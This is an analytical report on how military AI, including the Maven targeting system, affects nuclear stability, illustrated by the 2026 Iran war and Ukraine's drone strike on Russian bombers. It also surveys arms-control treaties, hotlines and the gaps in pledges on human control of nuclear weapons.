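After months of surveillance, the United States still had no reliable count of Iran's missiles. An American assessment in November 2026 put the total between 1,500 and 2,500, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes*. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, said that such estimates can have extremely low confidence even with all the classified information. An attacker that is unsure of the total cannot know when it has destroyed every missile, though even an accurate count would not show where the launchers are.

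### Advantages an attacker would lose against Russia or China

The hunt for Iranian launchers probably depended most on control of the air. FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) argues that Iran's system of underground missile bases failed because nothing protected the launchers when they came out. Israeli aircraft could hit the launch trucks and the tunnel entrances. Slow drones and short-range bombers would have much more trouble staying over Russia or China, which have far stronger air defences and more territory to move launchers in.

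The United States also needed control of the air to use cheap weapons. CSIS estimates that a long-range missile such as the Tomahawk costs around $3.5 million, while a guided bomb dropped from a nearby aircraft costs less than $100,000. The United States used about 1,100 stealth cruise missiles and more than 1,000 Tomahawks in the war, according to the Oman Observer. Even if each missile hit a different target, they would account for only about a sixth of the 13,000 targets that American forces hit in 38 days. The number of stealth missiles used was close to the number left in the American stockpile. Against Russia or China, the United States would probably run short of long-range weapons long before its software ran out of targets.

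Agents gave Israel another advantage that would be hard to repeat. BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War* cites a report that operatives inside Iran helped to target mobile launchers in real time. CSIS's *Air Superiority in the Twenty-First Century* describes such covert attacks as a continuing threat, but says the attacker must rebuild its network before trying again. The defender can also use that time to look for hidden drones.

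The attackers in Iran also did not need to destroy every launcher at once, because they could hunt again the next day for any that escaped. North Korea resembles Iran more than Russia or China does, because it is smaller and has weaker defences, but any launcher that escaped there might fire a nuclear missile. The hunts in Iran therefore give small nuclear powers reason to worry about their launchers, but do little to justify an attack on those powers.

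### Two thousand targets in four days

The United States struck 2,000 targets in the first four days of the 2026 war. South Asian Voices calculates that this was 45 times the pace of the campaign against the Islamic State, which took about six months to hit as many. American officials credited part of the speed to the Maven Smart System, decision-support software that Palantir builds for the Pentagon.

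CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how Maven gathers drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals and other data on one map. Computer-vision software draws a yellow box around each possible target. The user can select one, compare the distance, time and fuel for each aircraft or weapon that could reach it, order a strike, and watch the result. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team that had more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq.

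*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Anthropic's large language model, Claude, was part of Maven from late 2024, and that commanders could use the combined system to rank targets by importance and draw up a new list within minutes of a damage report. The Washington Post's sources said that Maven, with Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets and given their coordinates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. Anthropic later lost its place in Pentagon systems after refusing to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign, said in DefenseScoop that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, but that AI could do in seconds work that once took hours or days.

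The 45-fold figure exaggerates what AI contributed. In the slower war against the Islamic State, American aircraft supported local ground forces and often had to wait for small groups of fighters to appear. In Iran, American forces began with a target list that Central Command had kept for years. They hit about 1,000 targets on the first day, about 330 a day over the next three, and an average of about 340 a day over the whole 38 days. CSIS thinks the rate of new targets probably fell as the original list ran out, because staff had to identify and check each addition. Aircraft maintenance and tired crews also limited the pace.

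Still, CSIS estimates that the first day's total was ten times what would have been possible before Maven. A nuclear power that keeps its missiles in known silos and bases could reasonably worry about an enemy that can plan a thousand strikes in a day, even if planning is only one part of the attack. The nuclear power would also have less time to work out whether the strikes were meant for its nuclear forces. The danger is smaller for mobile launchers, because software can assign a weapon to a target in seconds only if the target's location is known.

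### The school at Minab

On 28 February an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a military base. According to Klare, a preliminary assessment by Central Command found that US intelligence maps did not show the building as a school, and that the site had gone onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But officials told the New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology.

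An outdated map would mislead a human planner too, but automation bias may have made the error harder to catch. South Asian Voices adds that Israeli personnel reportedly took 20 seconds to check targets from another AI system, Lavender. The Minab strike, however, came on the first day, when US forces were striking targets they had chosen long before. If the school was one of those targets, there was time to check it again, and a slower campaign might not have prevented the strike.

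Small error rates also matter more when there are many targets. If one in a hundred of the 13,000 targets in the American campaign was wrong, that would be 130 mistakes. In a war between nuclear powers whose nuclear and conventional forces are entangled, some such mistakes could hit nuclear weapons or their command posts. South Asian Voices warns that India or Pakistan could misread such an error as an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces. The attacker might not know it had made a mistake, and so might not explain it.

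### Iran's uranium and the argument for a bomb

Before the June 2025 attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% that weapons usually require. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. IAEA inspectors have not been able to check the stockpile since the attacks.

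In November 2026 the IAEA reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses. It also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant Iran had declared at Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Grossi had said in June that the uranium was widely thought to be near that plant. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the US State Department was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. The reward suggests that the United States has not learned everything it wants to know from satellites and AI, though it may know more than it says.

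Inside Iran, the attacks have strengthened the argument for building a bomb. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said in November that Iran's nuclear doctrine had not changed "for now", but acknowledged strong arguments on both sides of the debate. He said in Shafaq News' *Iranian general* that supporters of a change believe the old policy failed to protect Iran's nuclear sites. The Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, called for a review of the doctrine and for leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Iran has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Kamran Ghazanfari, a member of parliament, argued that nuclear-armed states have not used nuclear weapons on one another because each fears retaliation, and that Iran needs the same protection, according to Gândul's *Iranul ia în calcul dezvoltarea bombei atomice*.

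For two decades Iranian diplomats had cited Khamenei's religious ruling against nuclear weapons. His son and successor, Mojtaba Khamenei, has not said publicly whether it still applies, according to Sözcü's *ABD'nin başlattığı savaş, kabusunu gerçeğe dönüştürüyor*. Some of the public talk may be meant to pressure the United States. Leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and would not by itself produce a weapon, according to Libnanews' *Iran*.

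Much less evidence exists about the lessons other governments have drawn. They could conclude that Iran was attacked because it had no bomb, since nuclear-armed North Korea was left alone, or that Iran was attacked because it was getting close to one. Both could be true, but the implications depend on how close a state is to a bomb. Iran may already have enough material for several bombs, so it could be tempted to finish one. A state starting from nothing would have to spend years hiding scientists, factories and uranium from the kind of intelligence work that Israel did in Iran. Nuclear weapons also do not prevent every attack. India struck Pakistani air bases in May 2025, and Ukraine struck Russian bombers that June.

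AI has probably added only modestly to this incentive so far. Iranian politicians mostly cite the bombing and foreign threats, not the software used to compile target lists. But if AI makes it easier for strong air forces to defeat weak ones, more governments without nuclear weapons may conclude that conventional weapons cannot protect them. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green make a similar argument about states that already have nuclear weapons, which they say will rely more on them when losing a conventional contest.

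### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used 117 drones to attack several air bases deep inside Russia, in an operation it called Spider Web. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* reports that preparations took more than 18 months and that Ukrainian operatives smuggled about 150 drones into the country. Some of the bombers the drones hit can carry nuclear cruise missiles, though Russia had been using its bombers to fire conventional ones at Ukraine.

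Wan writes that Ukraine trained the drones with AI. Alfaro, in *We Suspected the Ukrainian Drone Strike Was Destructive*, reports that the drones carried AI algorithms for use if they lost their signal. But Janes describes them as first-person-view drones, which a pilot normally steers by video. AI may have been mainly a backup, and little public evidence shows how often it took over. Ukraine did not need AI to find the bombers, which stood in the open. A commercial satellite had photographed two of the apparent targets three days earlier.

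Estimates of the damage differ. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft and destroyed at least 13, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy claimed damage to 34% of Russia's bombers that carry cruise missiles, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*. American officials thought Ukraine had hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed 10 or 11, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed* (2025). Radio Free Europe counted at least 11 bombers destroyed at the Belaya base and another four destroyed or damaged at Olenya, according to National Security Journal.

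Wan estimates that the attack disabled 10 to 13 nuclear-capable bombers. The source is an article on the Russian website Pravda.ru, which is weak evidence, but the number is close to the American estimate. Estimates differ partly because they count different things, since a damaged bomber may fly again and some of the aircraft were not bombers.

Wan concludes that the attack effectively undermined Russia's nuclear forces. That conclusion seems too strong if it refers to Russia's ability to retaliate. Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles, which carry most of its deployed warheads. Bombers on a runway are also the easiest part of a nuclear force to find, so their loss is little evidence that anyone could destroy the rest.

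Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Some Russian experts suggested that it might, and some military bloggers openly demanded it, but Wan found no similar calls from officials. Only seven months earlier, Russia had formally widened its conditions for nuclear use to include aggression by a non-nuclear state backed by a nuclear one. Ukraine reportedly did not tell the United States about the attack in advance, though Russia could not be sure of that at the time.

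The Kremlin's restraint shows that a nuclear power can lose part of its nuclear force to a conventional attack without retaliating with the rest. But Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with, and Russia could see that Ukraine had attacked the bombers because of the conventional war. If the United States had destroyed the same aircraft, Russia would have had much more reason to fear that its missiles would be attacked next.

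The danger from hidden drones may also be greatest before a war begins, because many mobile launchers spend peacetime in garrisons whose locations rivals already know. An enemy might hit them there without having to track them. Sima Shine, a former research director of the Mossad, compared Israel's strikes on Iranian launch vehicles with Spider Web. A government that feared such strikes could build shelters and guard the roads around its bases. It could also send its launchers into the countryside at the first sign of a crisis, which would make them safer but might look to a rival like preparation for an attack.

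## Nuclear treaties and hotlines, and what they leave out

When a country sends its mobile launchers out of their garrisons, its rivals have to guess whether it is protecting the launchers or preparing to fire. The United States and the Soviet Union spent decades writing agreements that made such guesses easier or limited the most alarming weapons. India and Pakistan later made a few of their own. None of these agreements mentions AI, but some cover things that AI now affects, such as missile defence and interference with warning systems.

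### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is the best precedent for limiting a technology because that technology threatens a state's ability to launch a second strike. A missile defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles left after a first strike. Suppose a state has 2,000 warheads on missiles and a surprise attack destroys 80% of them. If the attacker has 100 interceptors that never miss, 300 warheads still get through. If it has 400, none do, and a state that expects this has good reason to build more missiles in advance.

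The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union each have two missile defence sites with 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. The treaty also banned missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. New early-warning radars had to be at the edge of the country and face outwards, because a large radar in the interior could help guide interceptors.

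Each side checked the other with its own satellites, and both promised not to interfere with those satellites. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, and did not admit until 1989 that it broke the treaty.

Unforeseen technologies caused trouble for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In a statement attached to the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to discuss limits on future missile defences based on different physical principles. In 1985 the Reagan administration argued that this allowed it to develop and test space-based lasers. Some of the treaty's negotiators disagreed, and the Clinton administration dropped the argument in 1993. An agreement on AI would probably face this kind of dispute much sooner.

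President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the treaty ended six months later. China and Russia still use its reasoning. In a joint statement reported in ECNS's *China, Russia urge nuclear-weapon states to abandon Cold War mentality* (2025), they complained that Golden Dome, the planned US missile defense system, rejects the link between offensive and defensive weapons. They also objected that it would support research into disabling missiles before launch.

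If the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty were still in force, it would rule out Golden Dome and limit what AI could add to missile defence. Better software might help each of the 100 interceptors it allowed to hit its target, but they could never stop more than 100 warheads. The treaty did not, however, limit the search for submarines and mobile launchers.

### New START and what its expiry removed

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. SIPRI's estimates of deployed warheads are higher partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. Each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year and check how many warheads a particular missile carried. The two governments also exchanged data twice a year and told each other when missiles moved between bases.

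Much of this had stopped before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), inspections stopped with the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, saying he could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia also halted the data exchanges that year, though both sides said they still respected the limits.

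Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year, but Trump did not accept. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms-control official, told the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026". Fox News reports that he pointed to China's build-up and Russia's tactical weapons. Russia replied that a wider treaty should also include Britain and France. Ten months later there were still no negotiations with Russia or China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

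Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their statement, which Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but sets no limits. It does not mention AI, although The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) had relayed a report that the three were discussing it.

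New START did not restrict AI, but it restricted one of the quickest responses to fear of a rival's AI, which is to put stored warheads on existing missiles. SIPRI estimates that the United States has about 1,930 usable warheads in storage. Some are for shorter-range weapons and could not go on long-range missiles, but loading the rest would be much faster than building silos, and no treaty has forbidden it since February.

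AI can count silos in satellite images, but it cannot replace inspectors because the images don't show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. Planners who don't know the number may assume the worst and build enough weapons to match.

The inspections also show that an arsenal can be counted without becoming easy to attack. Inspectors could learn how many missiles belonged to a base, but the treaty did not give them the current locations of launchers on patrol. Better tracking weakens this protection, because details that were once safe to share, such as what a launcher looks like up close, could help a rival train its tracking software. A state with a small arsenal has the most to lose from sharing such details.

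China might still accept New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* cites the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China would be unlikely to exceed it even if it put a missile in every launcher it has. But an unverified voluntary limit could be unstable, and one that China never expects to reach would restrain it very little. Perry World House doubts that the Cold War model of arms control can be adapted at all to three nuclear peers.

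### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, has 191 parties. It recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. These five promise to negotiate in good faith to end the nuclear arms race. The other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

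IAEA inspectors measure uranium and plutonium, so their work doesn't cover military AI. A nuclear build-up in response to a rival's AI would be hard to reconcile with the promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to end the arms race, but the treaty sets no deadline for keeping that promise and gives nobody the power to enforce it.

In spring 2026 diplomats from 130 states spent four weeks in New York reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 22 May they gave up on an eight-page draft (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). Reviews in 2015 and 2022 had also failed. NDTV's *UN Nuclear Treaty Talks End Without Deal Amid US-Iran Dispute* reports that the conference's president, Do Hung Viet, said no single state had blocked agreement, but that a clause saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons was a very important reason for the failure. Iran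 wanted the text to condemn the attacks on its nuclear sites instead.

Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear-weapon states for resisting serious talks on disarmament. The drafts support this. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START was among the passages dropped during the talks, which failed even with the much weaker text.

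The treaty remains in force, and an agreement in New York would not have created binding rules on AI. The more serious worry is that governments without nuclear weapons may lose patience with a bargain the nuclear powers seem to ignore, just as the war in Iran gives some of them a new reason to want a bomb.

### Accidents and crises between Washington and Moscow

The Soviet Union and the United States set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It began as a teleprinter link, so that each government would have the other's exact words in writing. War on the Rocks (2026) recounts that the United States used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1987 the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, which exchange routine notices. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations, the American centre helped reassure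 the Kremlin on 11 September 2001 that the heightened US alert was not aimed at Russia. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents.

A hotline could help with several of the dangers that AI adds. A leader could use it to ask whether an alarming video was real, or to explain that a drone had malfunctioned. A secure written link is also harder to imitate than a voice on the telephone. But the other side may lie, and a missile arrives in half an hour or less, which leaves little time to write and translate a message and decide whether to believe it.

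The Soviet-American accidents agreement of 1971 requires each side to tell the other at once if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if it sees signs of interference with those systems or their communications, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. The negotiators had jamming and technical faults in mind, but the wording on interference plainly also covers malicious code in a radar network, whether or not an AI wrote it.

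However, the agreement requires governments to report the interference but does not ban it. A government that found such code would have to tell the most likely culprit, who could then hide its other intrusions better. The government might prefer to stay quiet and study the code. Neither side can check whether the other has kept this promise, because it would learn of an incident only from the other's report.

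The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 requires the crews of US and Soviet warships and military aircraft to keep clear of one another and not to simulate attacks. The two navies also agreed to meet every year to discuss complaints. Crews can see most violations for themselves. The agreement would be useful if an uncrewed vessel drove recklessly at a warship, though its rules assume that someone on board can exchange signals. It does not stop a navy from quietly following a missile submarine.

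Under the launch notification agreement of 1988, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area before it launches an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The other side's early-warning sensors can then confirm the launch. Such notices should also make warning software safer, because a detected launch that matches one is much less likely to be an attack.

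A launch notice helps only if it reaches the crews watching the radar. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible submarine-launched missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before the rocket fell into the sea. Software could do the useful and fairly modest job of matching notices to launches automatically.

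The European Council on Foreign Relations says the United States and Russia still apply a range of these Cold War measures. According to the Los Angeles Times, they also agreed in February 2026 to restore the high-level military dialogue they had suspended in 2021. The agreements for managing a crisis have outlasted the limits on the weapons, probably because they require little of either government, and neither has to give up a missile.

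### China's thinner set of agreements

China exchanges launch notices with Russia but has no such agreement with the United States and no equivalent of the risk reduction centres. But it voluntarily warned the United States and others before its missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. This suggests that Beijing sees some value in notification, even though it has rejected calls for a new agreement.

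In 1998 Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a leaders' hotline and a forum for discussing incidents at sea. They added a defence telephone link in 2008 and non-binding rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft in 2014. The hotlines have mattered less than the willingness to use them. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from the US defence secretary.

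Formal talks have been just as fragile. The United States and China met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China then declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China has traditionally refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. Xi did not repeat that condition in Shenzhen, which may be a small opening or may only have been politeness to his guests.

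Nuclear powers already need a working channel. According to War on the Rocks, Washington and Beijing came close to war in spring 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, because of an intelligence report that AI had produced and that was false. In September the two governments agreed to create a channel for AI incidents.

### India and Pakistan

In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. They exchange lists of these facilities every January, and did so again in 2026, even though after the Pahalgam attack Pakistan had claimed the right to suspend all its agreements with India. The lists are secret, and neither side inspects the other's sites. India could therefore leave out a facility it wants to hide, but the agreement would then not protect that facility.

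The ban covers reactors, enrichment plants and other places that hold nuclear material, whatever weapon or software an attacker uses. That might include a warhead store. Whether the ban would have protected the Kirana Hills, the subject of the rumour in May 2025, probably depends on what is there and whether Pakistan had listed it. The ban does not cover missile launchers, air bases or command posts unless they hold nuclear material, so it offers little protection against a strike like the one on Nur Khan or a search for mobile launchers.

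Since 2005 India and Pakistan have also had to give each other at least three days' notice before testing a ballistic missile that flies from one point on land to another. The missile must keep well away from the border. Cruise missiles are exempt. In August 2005, days after the two sides settled the terms, Pakistan tested its Babur cruise missile without telling India and pointed out that the terms did not require notice.

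A third agreement, from 2007, requires each country to tell the other about any accident with its own nuclear weapons that could cause radioactive fallout or a risk of nuclear war. It did not clearly apply when India's stray BrahMos missile landed in Pakistan in March 2022, because the missile carried no nuclear warhead. India publicly acknowledged the launch two days later. A rule covering any missile that crosses the border by mistake would be more useful, since the country it is flying towards cannot tell what it carries.

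The hotline between the Indian and Pakistani armies' directors of military operations dates from 1971, and the directors used it to agree on the ceasefire of May 2025. The two countries' foreign ministries agreed to set up another in 2004. Both hotlines depend on somebody answering and are too slow to help when a missile gives less than a minute's warning.

### Cruise missiles and drones

Much of the fighting in May 2025 involved cruise missiles and drones, which nuclear agreements barely cover. One exception was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their land-based ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate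 Military AI Risks* describes how they did this by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads.

The INF Treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. India and Pakistan were never parties to it. Even if they had been, the treaty would not have covered a BrahMos with a range of 290 kilometres, though it would have covered the 800-kilometre version that India is developing.

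The other instruments deal with exports or are voluntary. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of supplier countries, is strictest about exports of missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The Hague Code of Conduct asks its members to announce ballistic missile launches but does not cover cruise missiles. SIPRI finds that these arrangements cover only parts of the threat, and that no binding agreement deals specifically with armed drones. A state can therefore put AI guidance in a cruise missile or an armed drone and test it near a rival's nuclear forces without having to notify anyone under these arrangements.

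### Where the gaps are

| Agreement | Parties | Status in December 2026 | Reach over AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty (1972) | US, Russia | Ended 2002 | Would have capped the interceptors that AI could improve |
| New START (2010) | US, Russia | Expired February 2026 | None directly, but it capped one response to a rival's AI |
| NPT (1968) | 191 states | In force, with no agreed review since 2010 | None |
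| Hotline (1963) and risk centres (1987) | US, Russia | Working | Can carry questions about false alarms and cyber incidents |
| Accidents agreement (1971) | US, Russia | In force | Requires notice of interference with warning systems |
| Incidents at Sea (1972) | US, Russia | In force | Restrains risky manoeuvres, but not tracking |
| Launch notification (1988) | US, Russia; China and Russia have their own | In force | Helps warning software to recognise tests |
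| Ban on attacking nuclear facilities (1988) | India, Pakistan | In use | Covers listed sites against any attack, but not launchers |
| Notice of missile tests (2005) | India, Pakistan | Not publicly ended | Ballistic missiles only |
| Army hotline (1971) | India, Pakistan | Used in May 2025 | Can help to correct a fake or a mistake |

No agreement limits the use of AI to track nuclear forces. Arms control has instead tended to protect the satellites that do the tracking, because governments also used them to count missiles. New START contained such a protection, which ended when the treaty lapsed. A state that fears a rival's image analysis now has slightly less legal reason to leave the satellites alone.

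No agreement clearly bans cyberattacks on nuclear command networks. The closest is a 1989 Soviet-American agreement on dangerous military activities, in which the two armed forces promised to avoid interfering with each other's command networks in peacetime in ways that could hurt people or damage equipment. That wording probably does not cover code that only copies messages or lies dormant until a war. The agreement also does not bind China or any other nuclear power.

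The nine nuclear powers have no forum of their own. The five recognised by the NPT have met since 2010 in the P5 process, most recently in October 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) notes that these meetings are infrequent and never involve heads of state. They also exclude India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. All nine belong to the Conference on Disarmament, along with 56 other countries. The Conference decides by consensus and has not produced a treaty since negotiating the nuclear test ban in 1996.

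## Pledges and talks on AI and nuclear weapons

Since 2022, several governments have promised that people, not machines, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Diplomats call this principle human control. It has wide support but no agreed meaning, and none of the international promises is legally binding. Their wording still matters because it determines how much AI a state could put into its nuclear command system (NC3) without breaking its promise.

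### Promises from 2022 to 2024

In July 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the first joint promise to keep people involved in, and in control of, every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. They made it in a working paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A working paper commits only the governments that submit it, and that conference ended without agreement. The word "informing" makes the promise broad. An early-warning radar informs a decision, so on a natural reading people have to control the warning as well as the launch. But the word "critical" weakens the promise, because the three governments did not list the actions they had in mind.

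In February 2023 the United States put nearly the same sentence into the first version of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The final version, published that November, left the sentence out. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration. They agree, among other things, to test military AI, train the people who use it, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These rules are sensible for any software in a warning centre, but they include no promise about nuclear weapons.

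Countries took up the sentence again at a series of international summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). China and the United States both endorsed a general call to action at the first, in The Hague in February 2023. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a Blueprint for Action that included the 2022 wording on nuclear weapons. They included the three countries that wrote the working paper, but not China, which had sent a delegation. Support fell at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, where only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document. Neither China nor the United States endorsed it.

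China accepted a nuclear promise in a bilateral meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is much narrower than the 2022 wording because it covers the decision but not the actions that inform it. It was also a statement by two leaders, and Biden had two months left in office. Little further cooperation had followed by the time Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026).

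In December 2024 the US Congress wrote into the annual defence law that AI should not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a statement of policy, and a later Congress could repeal it, but a president can't drop it as easily as a summit pledge.

### The General Assembly's demand

In autumn 2025 Mexico proposed the first UN resolution devoted to AI in nuclear command, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23.

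The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) goes further than any of the earlier promises. The Assembly demands human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies saying that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to explain how they implement them. It also calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce the risk of misreading a rival. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding.

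The vote on the resolution was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists six nuclear powers among the opponents (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea), along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other three nuclear powers (China, India and Pakistan) abstained, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, so no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution.

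The stated reasons differ. France, the United Kingdom and the United States said the resolution ignored AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and RSIS describes China's reasoning as similar. Russia thought it was too early for the General Assembly to take up the subject, because the nuclear powers had not yet discussed it among themselves. Pakistan objected that the resolution dealt only with command systems and left out other ways AI affects nuclear risk. It also said the resolution overlooked differences in how nuclear powers manage those systems and what they disclose about them. RSIS gives no reasons for India, Israel or North Korea.

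The Western complaint describes the text accurately. The preamble lists many dangers of AI in nuclear command but mentions benefits only for disarmament and its verification. It does not mention that faster analysis could give a leader more time to think. But this seems a weak reason to vote against a demand for human control that all three governments had largely accepted in 2022. RSIS suspects that the nuclear powers wanted to stop even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about their behaviour.

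Another vote on the same day supports that suspicion, at least for Britain and France. The Assembly adopted a general resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States opposed it, but Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan did not. Britain and France were thus willing to have the UN discuss military AI, as long as the text was not about their nuclear command systems.

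Russia's objection would be more convincing if the nuclear powers had been discussing the subject seriously. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that they have failed to hold sustained talks on how each would put human control into practice. The P5 process is the obvious place for such talks, but there is no public sign that its members agreed on anything about AI at their October 2026 meeting.

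Russia has promoted its own UN resolution on AI. A General Assembly committee approved the draft in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to the Russian news site CNews (*Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ*, 2026). The draft concerns developing countries' access to AI and explicitly excludes military uses.

### Two accounts of the September summit

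Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They settled some of the details when Xi visited Washington in September.

The two governments' accounts overlap on most practical points. War on the Rocks quotes the American account, which announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a separate communication channel for incidents. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry also announced a dialogue, a November round and an incident channel. The Chinese account adds that the two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI".

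The United States and China describe the subject of the talks differently. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. Asked about this, the Chinese ministry said that it respected the American wording, which falls short of adopting it. The difference could matter if the talks ever produced rules, because "super intelligence" might cover only the most advanced models and exclude the software that filters radar tracks or recognises launchers, which can be fairly simple.

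The Chinese account also includes the statement that "AI must be kept under human control", as quoted by War on the Rocks. This is broader than the 2024 promise because it applies to all AI, but vaguer because it does not mention nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks quotes no matching sentence from the American side. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

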